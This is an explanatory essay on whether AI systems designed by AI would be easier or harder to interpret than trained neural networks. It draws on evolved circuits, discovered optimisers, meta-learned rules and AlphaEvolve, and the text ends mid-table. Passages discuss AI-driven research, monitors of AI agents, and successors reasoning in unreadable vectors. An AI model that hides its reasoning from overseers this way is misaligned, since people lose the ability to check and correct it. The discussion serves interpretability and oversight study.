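# Would AI Systems Designed by AI Be Easier or Harder to Understand than Trained Neural Networks?

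## What is meant by an interpretable system and by an AI-designed one

The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained networks, meaning neural networks whose numerical weights are set by an optimisation process rather than by a programmer. Their developers can run, test and adjust them, but nobody can fully explain how they do most of what they do. These systems now carry out a growing share of AI research, including work on the models that will replace them. Researchers disagree about where this leads. Successor systems, which are AI systems that an earlier AI system has wholly or largely designed, might be stranger and more opaque than anything now in use. Or a capable AI designer might do what human engineers have not, and produce systems that a person can read as they would a well-written program.

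### How a trained network comes about

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that encode an image or text, multiplies them by other numbers (the weights), adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and feeds the output into another round of the same steps. Engineers choose the architecture, which sets how many rounds there are, how many numbers each one produces, and how they connect. They also write the training code and gather the data. They do not write the weights, which start out random, so the network's output is noise at first.

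Training then runs in a loop. The code applies the network to a batch of examples and computes a loss, a single number for how far the outputs fall from the right ones. For a language model the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Calculus supplies, for every weight *w*, the slope of the loss *L* with respect to that weight, and the code moves the weight a small step downhill:

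*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. After enough repetitions over enough text, billions of weights settle at values that give good predictions. Nobody decides what a particular weight is for. The formula accounts only for the loss, so whether a person could understand the result does not affect the update.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant. He writes that a model's makers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener sets the water, the light and the trellis, but the mechanisms that emerge inside are hard to predict or explain. People often call such a model a black box. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) considers the term not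 quite right, because anyone who has the model can look at every weight in it but lacks a way to link those millions or billions of numbers to concepts that people care about. The paper contrasts this with a linear model that predicts a salary from age and years of schooling. That model has two main weights, one for each variable, and a reader can compare them directly.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found that most individual neurons in their language models respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Using a technique that separates these concepts, researchers have identified over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei believes that even a small model may contain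 a billion or more. The field has therefore made progress, but it has identified only a small part of what these networks contain.

### One sum in three forms

A very small case shows what there is to understand. Take the task of adding two bits, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, where the answer has a sum digit and a carry digit. As a lookup table:

| a | b | carry | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
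| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A neural network can add two bits, *a* and *b*, with two units. The first outputs 1 when 4.83*a* + 4.79*b* is greater than 7.31, and otherwise 0. The second outputs 1 when 5.12*a* + 5.07*b*, minus 10.3 times the first unit's output, is greater than 2.4, and otherwise 0. These values are illustrative, but training produces similarly untidy ones. Trying the four possible inputs shows that the first unit computes the carry and the second the sum, and that the exact decimals hardly matter. This is a small example of mechanistic interpretability, and it takes only a minute or two because the network has just seven numbers.

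As code:

```
carry = a AND b
sum   = a XOR b     (1 when exactly one of the two is 1)
```

An addition table lists every answer without showing how to add. For two 32-bit numbers it would need 2⁶⁴ rows, about 18 billion billion, while code could add them with a short loop that passes the carry from one column to the next. Someone who reads that loop can predict sums that nobody has tried. Roughly, a system is interpretable if a specified reader can work out how it produces its behaviour and can predict that behaviour in new cases.

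Code does not guarantee it, though. The following line is also a correct program for the same task:

```
(148 >> (4*a + 2*b)) & 3
```

In binary, 148 is 10010100, which is the lookup table packed into pairs of digits. The expression shifts to the pair it needs and keeps only those two digits. The line is shorter than the readable version, but most people would have to work through it on paper to see why it works. It is an explicit program, since it consists of symbolic instructions in a programming language, but it is not very legible, where "legible" means that a stated reader can read it with reasonable effort.

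### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) found that researchers used "interpretable" to mean several different things, and he distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

The strictest sense is *simulatability*: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that this could refer to either the size of the model or the computation needed for a single run. A decision tree thirty yes-or-no questions deep can have over a billion endpoints but settles any one case in at most thirty steps, so a person could follow each decision without grasping the whole tree. His second sense is *decomposability*, where each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns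 the learning procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will converge on a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Explicit programs are not interpretable by nature either, and a large one can fail on all three counts. In an extreme case, someone could print a trained network as source code, with one multiplication or addition per line. Nobody could step through the billions of lines, no line would mean anything by itself, and the program would still be a product of gradient descent.

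Less artificial programs can fail in the same ways. A program can be too long for a person to simulate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used its model Claude to shorten a machine-checkable proof (one written so that a small program can confirm every step) from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which is still many times the length of a book. A program's parts can also be hard to interpret, because a variable may not match any concept that a person has, and even a familiar label does not always help much. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If a trained network wrote the program, the process that produced it is as poorly understood as that network.

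Lipton observes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. People explain their decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be different from the one that produced the decision. An AI's documentation of a system it designed would be an explanation of this kind. It could be very useful, but readers would still need a way to check it.

### Four layers and three readers

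An AI working on a successor could design any of four things. The first is the research code and the architecture. The second is the learning rule, the formula by which training changes the weights, which is currently some variant of gradient descent. The third is the learned content, which today means the weights themselves. The fourth is the reasoning at run time, the steps the finished system takes on a given problem. Many current language models write a chain of thought, text they produce while working towards an answer. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps instead stay in the model's internal vectors of numbers.

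A system can be readable at one layer and opaque at another. The learning rule given above fits on one line, but the weights it produces are opaque. A present-day language model has readable code and a readable learning rule, but its weights are largely unreadable, and it is readable at run time only to the extent that its chain of thought reflects what the model is computing. Replacing the written chain of thought with latent reasoning makes the run-time layer unreadable, though the code may change by only a few lines. An opaque layer can also produce a readable one. An AI might devise a learning rule that no person can follow and use it to train a model small enough for people to analyze, or an opaque network might write a short, clear program that then does the job without it. A forecast that AI-designed systems will be opaque or transparent therefore needs to specify which layer it means.

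It also has to specify a reader. For human readers, there is some evidence about code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of the company's staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly on a par by mid-2026, and the company expected it to be better within the year. But even if each line is as good as a human's, there are many more lines to read. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, by Rai, cites the company's stock-market filing as putting the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Volume is a fair measure of how much there is to read, though a poor one of useful output. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot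 keep up.

A second reader could be an AI system weaker than the designer, perhaps an older model that people have more reason to trust, which would read the design and report back to them. AI systems already do most of the checking of AI work at Anthropic. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

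The third reader is the designing AI itself. It may understand almost all of the code that it wrote line by line, but it would not necessarily understand weights produced by training. An AI that produces its successor by gradient descent would face the same matrices of numbers that human engineers face now. It could study them with more speed and patience, but it would have no guide to what they mean. Even a design that the AI understands perfectly may be unintelligible to people, who would then have to trust the AI's account of it.

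### How much of AI research AI now does

Anthropic's essay describes the end point as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which it and others call recursive self-improvement. The essay adds that "we are not there yet". Progress toward that point is hard to establish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

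Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and Rai reports a figure of more than 90% from the filing for September. Writing code is only part of research, so the company also used Slack messages and other internal records to build an index that rates research tasks from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

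OpenAI's figures are also self-reported. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's November report, which has the same main title, estimates that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour research tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

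OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, its September model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

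As an outside check, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. In a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model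 training on its own.

At the end of 2026, AI does much of the outermost layer of the work, such as writing training code, under human direction, and occasionally contributes an idea. Optimisation still sets the weights. There is no obvious reason for a network made this way to be more or less opaque than its predecessor, whether a person or an AI wrote the training code. The disagreement is about how understandable systems will be when AI takes over the design decisions too.

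### Two expectations

One view is that AI-designed systems will be very hard for people to understand. An automated search keeps whatever scores well, and the score does not normally include how easy a design is to understand. Human designs stay partly readable because their designers have to keep them in their heads and pass them on to colleagues, but these constraints are weaker for an AI with a far larger working memory. If writing out its reasoning slows a model down, the designer can drop the text and let the model reason in vectors, as happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from 2025. Each generation would also start from one that people only half understood, so people could understand less and less over time. According to Raj, Anthropic said when it published its index that AI's growing role could make increasingly capable systems harder for people to understand or control.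 OpenAI acknowledged in its September report that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

On the opposite view, networks are opaque because nobody knows how to write, by hand, a program that recognises a cat or translates a sentence, so people train networks to do it. Gradient descent finds a solution that works and leaves it in the weights. An AI that was very good at both programming and analysing networks could work out what a network had learned and rewrite it as an explicit program, with a proof that the program does what it should. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed a route to safe AI along these lines. Part of the obstacle today is labour. Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers had traced only a small number of a model's circuits, by hand, and expect there to be millions. Capable AI would reduce the human labour needed, and the company already uses AI to label the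 features it finds. On this view, opacity will last only until machines can explain what they have learned. The difficulty is that a short explanation may not always exist. Two-bit addition fits into two lines, but it is much less clear that any program a person could read would be able to recognise a cat.

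## Why a search for performance alone tends to yield designs nobody understands

Much of the case for expecting opaque successors rests on an argument about search. A search here means any procedure that produces candidate designs, gives each one a score and keeps those that score best. Gradient descent is a search through possible weights, with the loss as its score. An AI system that tried thousands of architectures and kept the fastest learner would be running a search at another layer. The argument goes like this:

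1. The search keeps whichever designs score best.
2. The score measures what a design does, and leaves out how easily anyone could understand it.
3. Of all the designs that would score well, only a small share are readable.
4. Nothing else in the search favours the readable ones, so it will probably return an unreadable one.
5. A wider search takes in many more unreadable designs and few more readable ones, so the odds get worse.

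Suppose a search is equally likely to return any design that reaches the required score. The chance of getting a readable design is then the fraction of those designs that are readable. To use made-up numbers, engineers' usual conventions might allow 1,000 designs that reach the score, 500 of them readable. Without the conventions, there might be a million such designs, 600 of them readable, and the chance would fall from one in two to about one in 1,700. The number of readable designs hardly grows because engineers adopted many of their conventions to keep designs readable.

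Another version of the argument does not depend on counting designs. Readable designs are a subset of all designs, so the best design overall scores at least as well as the best readable one. A developer who cares only about the score therefore has no reason to limit the search to readable designs. The best readable design could still tie for the top score, and if it doesn't, we can't infer the size of the gap from this argument.

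### Where the argument can fail

Designs are best counted by mechanism, because the number of different mechanisms that work can be small even when the number of working settings is enormous. For example, the carry unit from the two-bit adder outputs 1 when *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* is greater than a threshold *t*. If each of the three numbers can be anything from 0.01 to 10.00 in steps of 0.01, there are a billion settings. About 167 million of them compute the carry correctly, and only 220 of those consist of whole numbers, so a search that checked only for correctness would almost certainly return a setting with decimals. But a person who understands one of these working units understands them all, because in each one neither weight exceeds the threshold alone, but their sum does.

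Sometimes a search finds the mechanism that people already use. Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware* reviews attempts to breed electronic circuits by a computer version of natural selection. In one project, Miller and colleagues evolved many one-bit and two-bit adders from simple logic gates. By inspecting these adders, they could work out the principle of the ripple adder, in which each column passes its carry to the next. Nobody had built that principle into the score used to select circuits. These circuits were very small, however, and the group turned to automated data mining to look for principles in evolved two-bit and three-bit multipliers.

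The design a search finds also depends on where the search starts, which designs it can express, and which it can reach more easily. Gordon and Bentley call these influences biases, and they can make the resulting design easier to understand. If the encoding rules out feedback loops, for example, signals can only travel forwards through the circuit. According to the review, evolved circuits of this kind are often easier to understand than neural networks.

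A developer could also add a term for understanding to the score, or reward something that tends to go with it, such as small size. Gordon and Bentley describe pattern recognisers whose designers built in a preference for short descriptions, because these tend to cope better with new inputs. But a short description can still be hard to understand, as the packed one-line adder showed. Many practitioners have also left understanding out of the score on purpose. The review advises anyone who wants evolution to do the designing to judge a circuit "according to what it does, not how it does it".

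### Cannell's forecast and the replies to it

Jacob Cannell applied this line of thought to AI in *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021), an essay on the forum LessWrong ("DL" is deep learning, the training of many-layered networks). In his account, machine optimisation keeps taking over work that people used to do. Computer-vision researchers, for example, designed feature detectors by hand until the 2010s, when networks that learned their own features replaced them. People still designed the architecture and the learning rule, but researchers were already running automated searches over both, and he predicted that in the 2020s networks would come to reconfigure their own architectures and learning rules. He expected that interpretability would then fail and that the descendants of deep learning would be "more of a black box, not less".

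Cannell compared a network that redesigns itself to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch and played better than the earlier version that had beaten a human champion. Such a network might likewise discard the architectures and algorithms people had worked out, so what people knew about them would no longer apply. Cannell called this outcome quite possible but not inevitable.

Quintin Pope replied that such systems might be easier to interpret than current ones. A present-day language model sends everything through one stack of layers, which mixes different kinds of computation together, whereas the brain has regions for vision, hearing and so on. He expected self-optimising systems to specialise too. He also pointed out that neuroscientists have learned a surprising amount about the brain without designing it or knowing its learning algorithm, so people might still be able to interpret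 AI systems after losing control of their design.

Pope's most original point was that a network has its own interpretability problem, because its parts must be able to use each other's results. If one part detects leaves and another detects trees, the first must pass on its results in a form the second can use. The more varied the parts are, the more they need a common format. The network must also turn its internal representations into words at the output, so people should be able to apply the same translation to its intermediate layers. Researchers had already done something close to this with language models, and they often got readable words when they applied a model's final output step to its intermediate layers.

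Cannell granted some of this. He said he had been exploring something of a worst case and was "not actually convinced that interpretability is doomed". He thought the prospects were good if the result resembled a brain. People can study a fixed design for years, but he worried that a system that kept changing its own architecture, perhaps across many sites and organisations, could change faster than they could follow. He also expected systems to grow more complex very fast, and the cost of interpreting them to rise with their complexity, while developers' willingness to pay stayed much the same. He thought people would then have to hand the work to AI systems they already trusted. On readable outputs, he observed that computers of the 1950s and of 2021 both have inputs and outputs that people can read, but the newer machine is enormously harder to understand.

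Neither of them measured how the effort of interpretation grows, and most of their disagreement depends on that. Cannell's timetable looks too fast so far, since the leading models do not yet redesign themselves from within. He also set aside an older picture of self-improvement, in which an AI reads papers, discusses ideas with researchers and rewrites source code. That is much closer to what Claude and Codex now do. It leaves code and conversations that people can at least inspect, whereas a network that rewired itself would not.

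Another commenter under the essay gave examples of people running score-only searches too. He had improved on three peer-reviewed deep-learning papers, in each case, he said, because the authors had not fully understood why their technique worked. He had also found two fairly obvious bugs in a popular optimisation library. Training had compensated for the bugs, so the code still scored well enough to hide them, though it performed worse than it could have. This is one person's anecdote, but it suggests that the human-designed parts of today's systems are less well understood than their readable code implies.

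### A circuit that evolved on a real chip

Electronics provides a small-scale test of the argument. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex on a field-programmable gate array. This is a chip made of many small cells, whose functions and connections the user sets by writing bits to a memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to set, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible configurations.

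The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. The task would have been easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the waves repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task was impossible.

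The search began with 50 random strings of bits. For each string, a computer configured the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

| *k*₁ · (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ · (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

where Thompson chose the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that simply copied its input to its output would score zero. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents that the program chose with a preference for high scores, mixing their bits and flipping two or three at random. No part of this rewarded a tidy layout or a familiar method.

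After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By about generation 4,100 it seemed perfect, and Thompson stopped at 5,000, after two to three weeks. The program had made about 250,000 evaluations, a tiny fraction of the 10⁵⁴² possible designs. It therefore worked by making small improvements from an arbitrary starting point, whereas the simple *R*/*N* calculation assumes a random draw from all the good designs. The design it reached was still very strange.

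To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 were needed. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers intended its cells to be logic gates, which output either 0 or 1, but the circuit found by the search used them as the analogue components they physically are.

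Thompson also explained why a person would not have produced such a design. Designing it on paper would require solving equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at once, so engineers divide a system into parts, limit how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at higher levels. The search did not need to do this because it could measure what the chip did.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C to which the search had exposed it. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb, or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output began to flicker. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations restored perfect performance. Every chip also differs slightly from the next. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter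 (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. Digital designers follow rules that make such differences irrelevant, but Thompson's search had no such rules and tested designs on only one part of one chip.

### How far the analysis got

Thompson and his colleague Layzell later spent months on the circuit. They worked out a good deal about it, though Gordon and Bentley report that they called its workings "bizarre" and that some mechanisms remained unexplained. The circuit measures how long each pulse of the input lasts. All its feedback loops settle and stop within 20 billionths of a second of a pulse starting. When the pulse ends, they start to oscillate in a way that depends on how long it was, and the rest of the circuit turns this into a steady output.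 Thompson and Layzell understood that second stage well enough to simulate it. They could also explain the apparently unconnected cells, which lie on or next to the paths of signals whose exact delays matter.

The researchers could not find where the circuit stores the length of the pulse while everything in it is still. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy they built from separate chips reproduced the effect. They guessed that a stray electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away during the pulse. But their analysis did show that the circuit resets itself on every pulse, which makes it very unlikely to drift into new behaviour after months of use. So people can sometimes rule out a particular kind of failure without understanding the whole mechanism.

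Evolved circuits other than Thompson's have also been hard to explain. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell had trouble explaining a set of oscillators they had evolved from transistors. They could rule out one obvious mechanism, and found that replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

Gordon and Bentley describe a similar experiment with a more analysable result. Thompson and Layzell provided a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuits did not have to use, and scored each circuit under a range of operating conditions. The winning circuit used the clock, and a standard digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly. The scoring did not directly reward designs that could be simulated, but a circuit that relied on the quirks of a single chip would have failed some of the tests. Because the researchers changed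 both the scoring and the available parts, the experiment does not show which change made the difference. The winning circuit was still unusual in that it produced many brief stray signals, and Thompson suspected that it was a digital design of a kind that human designers would not produce.

A score-only search did with 32 cells what people had thought impossible, but the method did not take over electronics. Whitley and colleagues attribute this to the supply of chips. The manufacturer discontinued the model Thompson had used, and later chips came with encrypted configuration formats that researchers could not manipulate. Others in the field had pointed to the difficulty of scaling the method up and the time each test takes. Either way, the evidence about unconstrained evolution comes from a few very small circuits.

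### Radio chips that look random

A more recent case, from Princeton, concerns chips that work at very high radio frequencies, where the shape of the metal on the chip largely determines how it handles a signal. According to *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), experts with years of experience usually design these shapes by adjusting templates chosen in advance. The group instead uses inverse design, in which the engineer specifies the electrical behaviour they want and an algorithm searches for a shape that comes close to it.

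The search covers far more than the templates do. *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, a related paper by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, divides a surface into small cells, which allow almost any shape. If each cell of a 20-by-20 grid could be either metal or bare, there would be about 10¹²⁰ possible shapes. Calculating each candidate's physics in full would be slow, so a neural network learns to predict how a shape will behave. The method produces designs in minutes, including structures for broadband amplifiers.

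Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that the structures look randomly shaped and that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". He was commenting to the press, not reporting a long attempt at analysis that failed. The chips also differ from Thompson's circuit, though people often repeat his remark as if the two cases were the same. The physics of the chips is well known, and an engineer can use an electromagnetic simulator to calculate what one of these shapes will do, whereas simulation failed for Thompson's circuit. The engineer can therefore predict the chip's behaviour but cannot explain, in terms of parts and their purposes, why this shape works and a slightly different one would not.

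Electronics For You's *AI-Driven Design of Advanced Wireless Chips* reports Sengupta as saying that the AI sometimes produces flawed arrangements as well as efficient ones, so people still have to oversee it. They can check how well a finished design performs, but a design is harder to repair when nobody can say what each piece of metal is for.

A search that uses no neural network can also produce strange designs. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes later work by Chenna, who searches for chip layouts by guided random variation, without a neural network or training data. One component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts. The Princeton designs used a single layer of metal, while Chenna's method can work in three dimensions. This kind of search procedure can be an ordinary program that anyone can read, but that doesn't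 make the layouts it finds easier to understand.

Lohn, an engineer quoted by Salon, divided engineers into those who would accept a black box as long as it worked and those who needed to understand it. Accepting a black box is reasonable for a radio component with a narrow job, because engineers can test it at every frequency where it will operate. It is much harder to defend for a system with many possible inputs. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 binary inputs. Testing every combination once, at a million tests a second, would take longer than the age of the universe. A language model accepts vastly more inputs, so its developers can test only a tiny fraction of those it will receive in use.

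## What automated searches for better learning methods have produced

Researchers have also run automated searches for better ways to train neural networks. These searches make a useful natural experiment because different groups pursued much the same goal in two kinds of search space. Some searched among programs written as text, and others searched among the possible weights of a neural network. Both kinds of search favoured whatever trained models well. If selecting for performance were enough to make a design opaque, both should have produced designs that nobody can read.

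### Two optimisers

An optimiser is the part of the training code that turns gradients (the slopes of the loss) into changes in the weights. Many large models are trained with Adam, a refinement of gradient descent, or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum, and a running average of their squares. It divides the momentum by the square root of the second average, which adapts each weight's step to the usual size of its gradients.

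Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better optimiser among programs. Each candidate was a list of statements built from 45 mathematical functions, and the search began with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. At every step it picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and added, deleted or altered one statement in the copy. The new program then replaced the oldest. To score a program, the search used it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The result was Lion, which fits on three lines:

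*u* = sign(β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*)

*w* ← *w* − η(*u* + λ*w*)

*m* ← β₂*m* + (1 − β₂)*g*

Here *g* is the current gradient for a weight *w*, and *m* is its momentum. With the default β₁ = 0.9, the first line mixes nine parts of momentum with one part of gradient and keeps only the sign of the result, *u*. The second line moves the weight by the learning rate η, down if *u* is +1 and up if it is −1. It also pulls the weight slightly towards zero, with a strength set by λ, a standard way to stop weights growing too large. The third line updates the momentum. Its default β₂ = 0.99 makes past gradients influence the momentum for about ten times as many steps as the usual setting of 0.9.

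A person can work out individual updates by hand. For example, if a weight has a momentum of 0.02 and a gradient of −0.10, the mix is 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008. Because the mix is positive, the weight goes down by η, even though the latest gradient alone would have pushed it up. A gradient of −0.30 would have reversed the step.

The researchers got this formula by simplifying a program that the search had produced. Towards the end of a run, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output. Software removed these and left 12 statements, which included an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. The researchers removed the cosine because the next step overwrote it before anything used it, and the arcsine because the optimiser worked just as well without it. Three other statements squared the momentum, took the square root and divided the momentum by the result, which is a roundabout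 way of taking its sign. The researchers also merged two running averages, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109, into one. Multiplying the constants gives 0.997, but Lion uses 0.99, so they also changed the rule slightly.

The search also found other good optimisers, and Chen and colleagues chose Lion partly because it was simple. They had wanted simplicity from the start because they thought simple programs were easier to understand and more likely to work on new tasks. Lion is therefore readable partly because the search was over programs, and partly because the researchers wanted a short program and did some work to get one.

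Knowing what Lion does doesn't explain why it works. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which helps a model cope with new data. They cite a vision model that made more errors on its training images with Lion than with AdamW but was 2% more accurate on new ones. Some of Lion's other properties follow directly from the formula. For example, it needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. Lion's advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets.

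Because the rule is readable, other people can also repair it. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the abrupt jump in the sign function can stop some models from converging, and a later version of Lion replaces the function with a smooth arctangent. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), another search also arrived at sign-based steps. The optimiser it found switches off one of Adam's standard corrections and starts with small learning rates, which led the researchers to suggest that the small initial rates do the same job as the correction.

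In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) searched for a better optimiser by adjusting the weights of a neural network so that the models it trained would reach a low loss. This optimiser, also called VeLO, is a hierarchy of two kinds of network. For each array of weights in the model being trained, a network with a memory generates the parameters of a much smaller network, which then computes the change to each weight. Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, while the search for Lion took about 3,000 TPU-days, or 100 TPU-months, though the chips may not have been the same.

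Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO was more than 16 times faster than a tuned version of Adam on over 14% of their tasks, but an independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), found that it was no faster than competing optimisers at reducing the training loss. The evaluation also noted that a user must specify in advance how many steps the training will last. VeLO uses this number to estimate how much of the training remains, but no line of code shows how it uses the estimate. A researcher could learn something by giving VeLO different numbers and observing how its steps change. If it behaved badly on a new kind of model, though, the researcher could not fix it by replacing a term in a formula, for example with an arctangent.

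The two groups had different budgets and tasks, and only one was trying to find something readable, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. But searching among programs still produced a useful result, Lion, which Google uses to train the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

### A learning rule inside a network

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Under most learning rules that people have designed, the agent learns to predict a quantity the designers chose, usually the total reward it can expect from its current situation.

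*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a search for a rule to train reinforcement learning agents. Some of the agents' predictions have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes as input an agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of experience and produces targets for its actions and predictions. The agent then adjusts to match those targets more closely. The learning rule is therefore encoded in the meta-network's weights.

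To find the rule, the researchers ran many agents in many environments, estimated how a small change in the meta-network's weights would affect the agents' later rewards, and changed the weights in the direction that raised those rewards. This works like ordinary training, applied one level up. The discovered rule did better than existing rules on Atari video games, a standard benchmark, and also beat several leading methods on benchmarks not used in the search.

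Oh and colleagues then examined the unassigned predictions and found that they identified important events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards, and also the agent's future policy entropy, which measures how undecided it will be between actions. Nobody had specified that the rule should predict these things. But this finding describes what some of the rule's signals track, and a reader would need to know much more to work out how the rule will change an agent in a new situation. Researchers can at least start from the formula when a rule is hand-written, but they have to study this one in the same way they study the networks it trains.

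A search for better reinforcement learning doesn't have to end this way, since researchers have also looked for learning rules written as executable code. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted a severe lack of comparisons between approaches and set out to compare them on interpretability as well as performance.

### Language models that propose code

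Lion's search made random changes, and most of them were useless. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model propose the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that starts from a program supplied by the user, together with an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores:

1. The system picks a program from its database, along with some others that scored well.
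2. It puts them in a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model writes a change to the code, which the system applies.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the loop repeats.

An earlier Google system of this kind, FunSearch, evolved up to 20 lines of code at a time, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), other groups have since released similar open-source systems.

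One of AlphaEvolve's results runs in Google's data centres. The company's scheduler, Borg, must decide which machine should run each incoming job. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of memory, the spare memory is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a function that gives each suitable machine a score, and Borg prefers the machine with the highest one:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

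Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. For example, a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory would produce these scores:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| B | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
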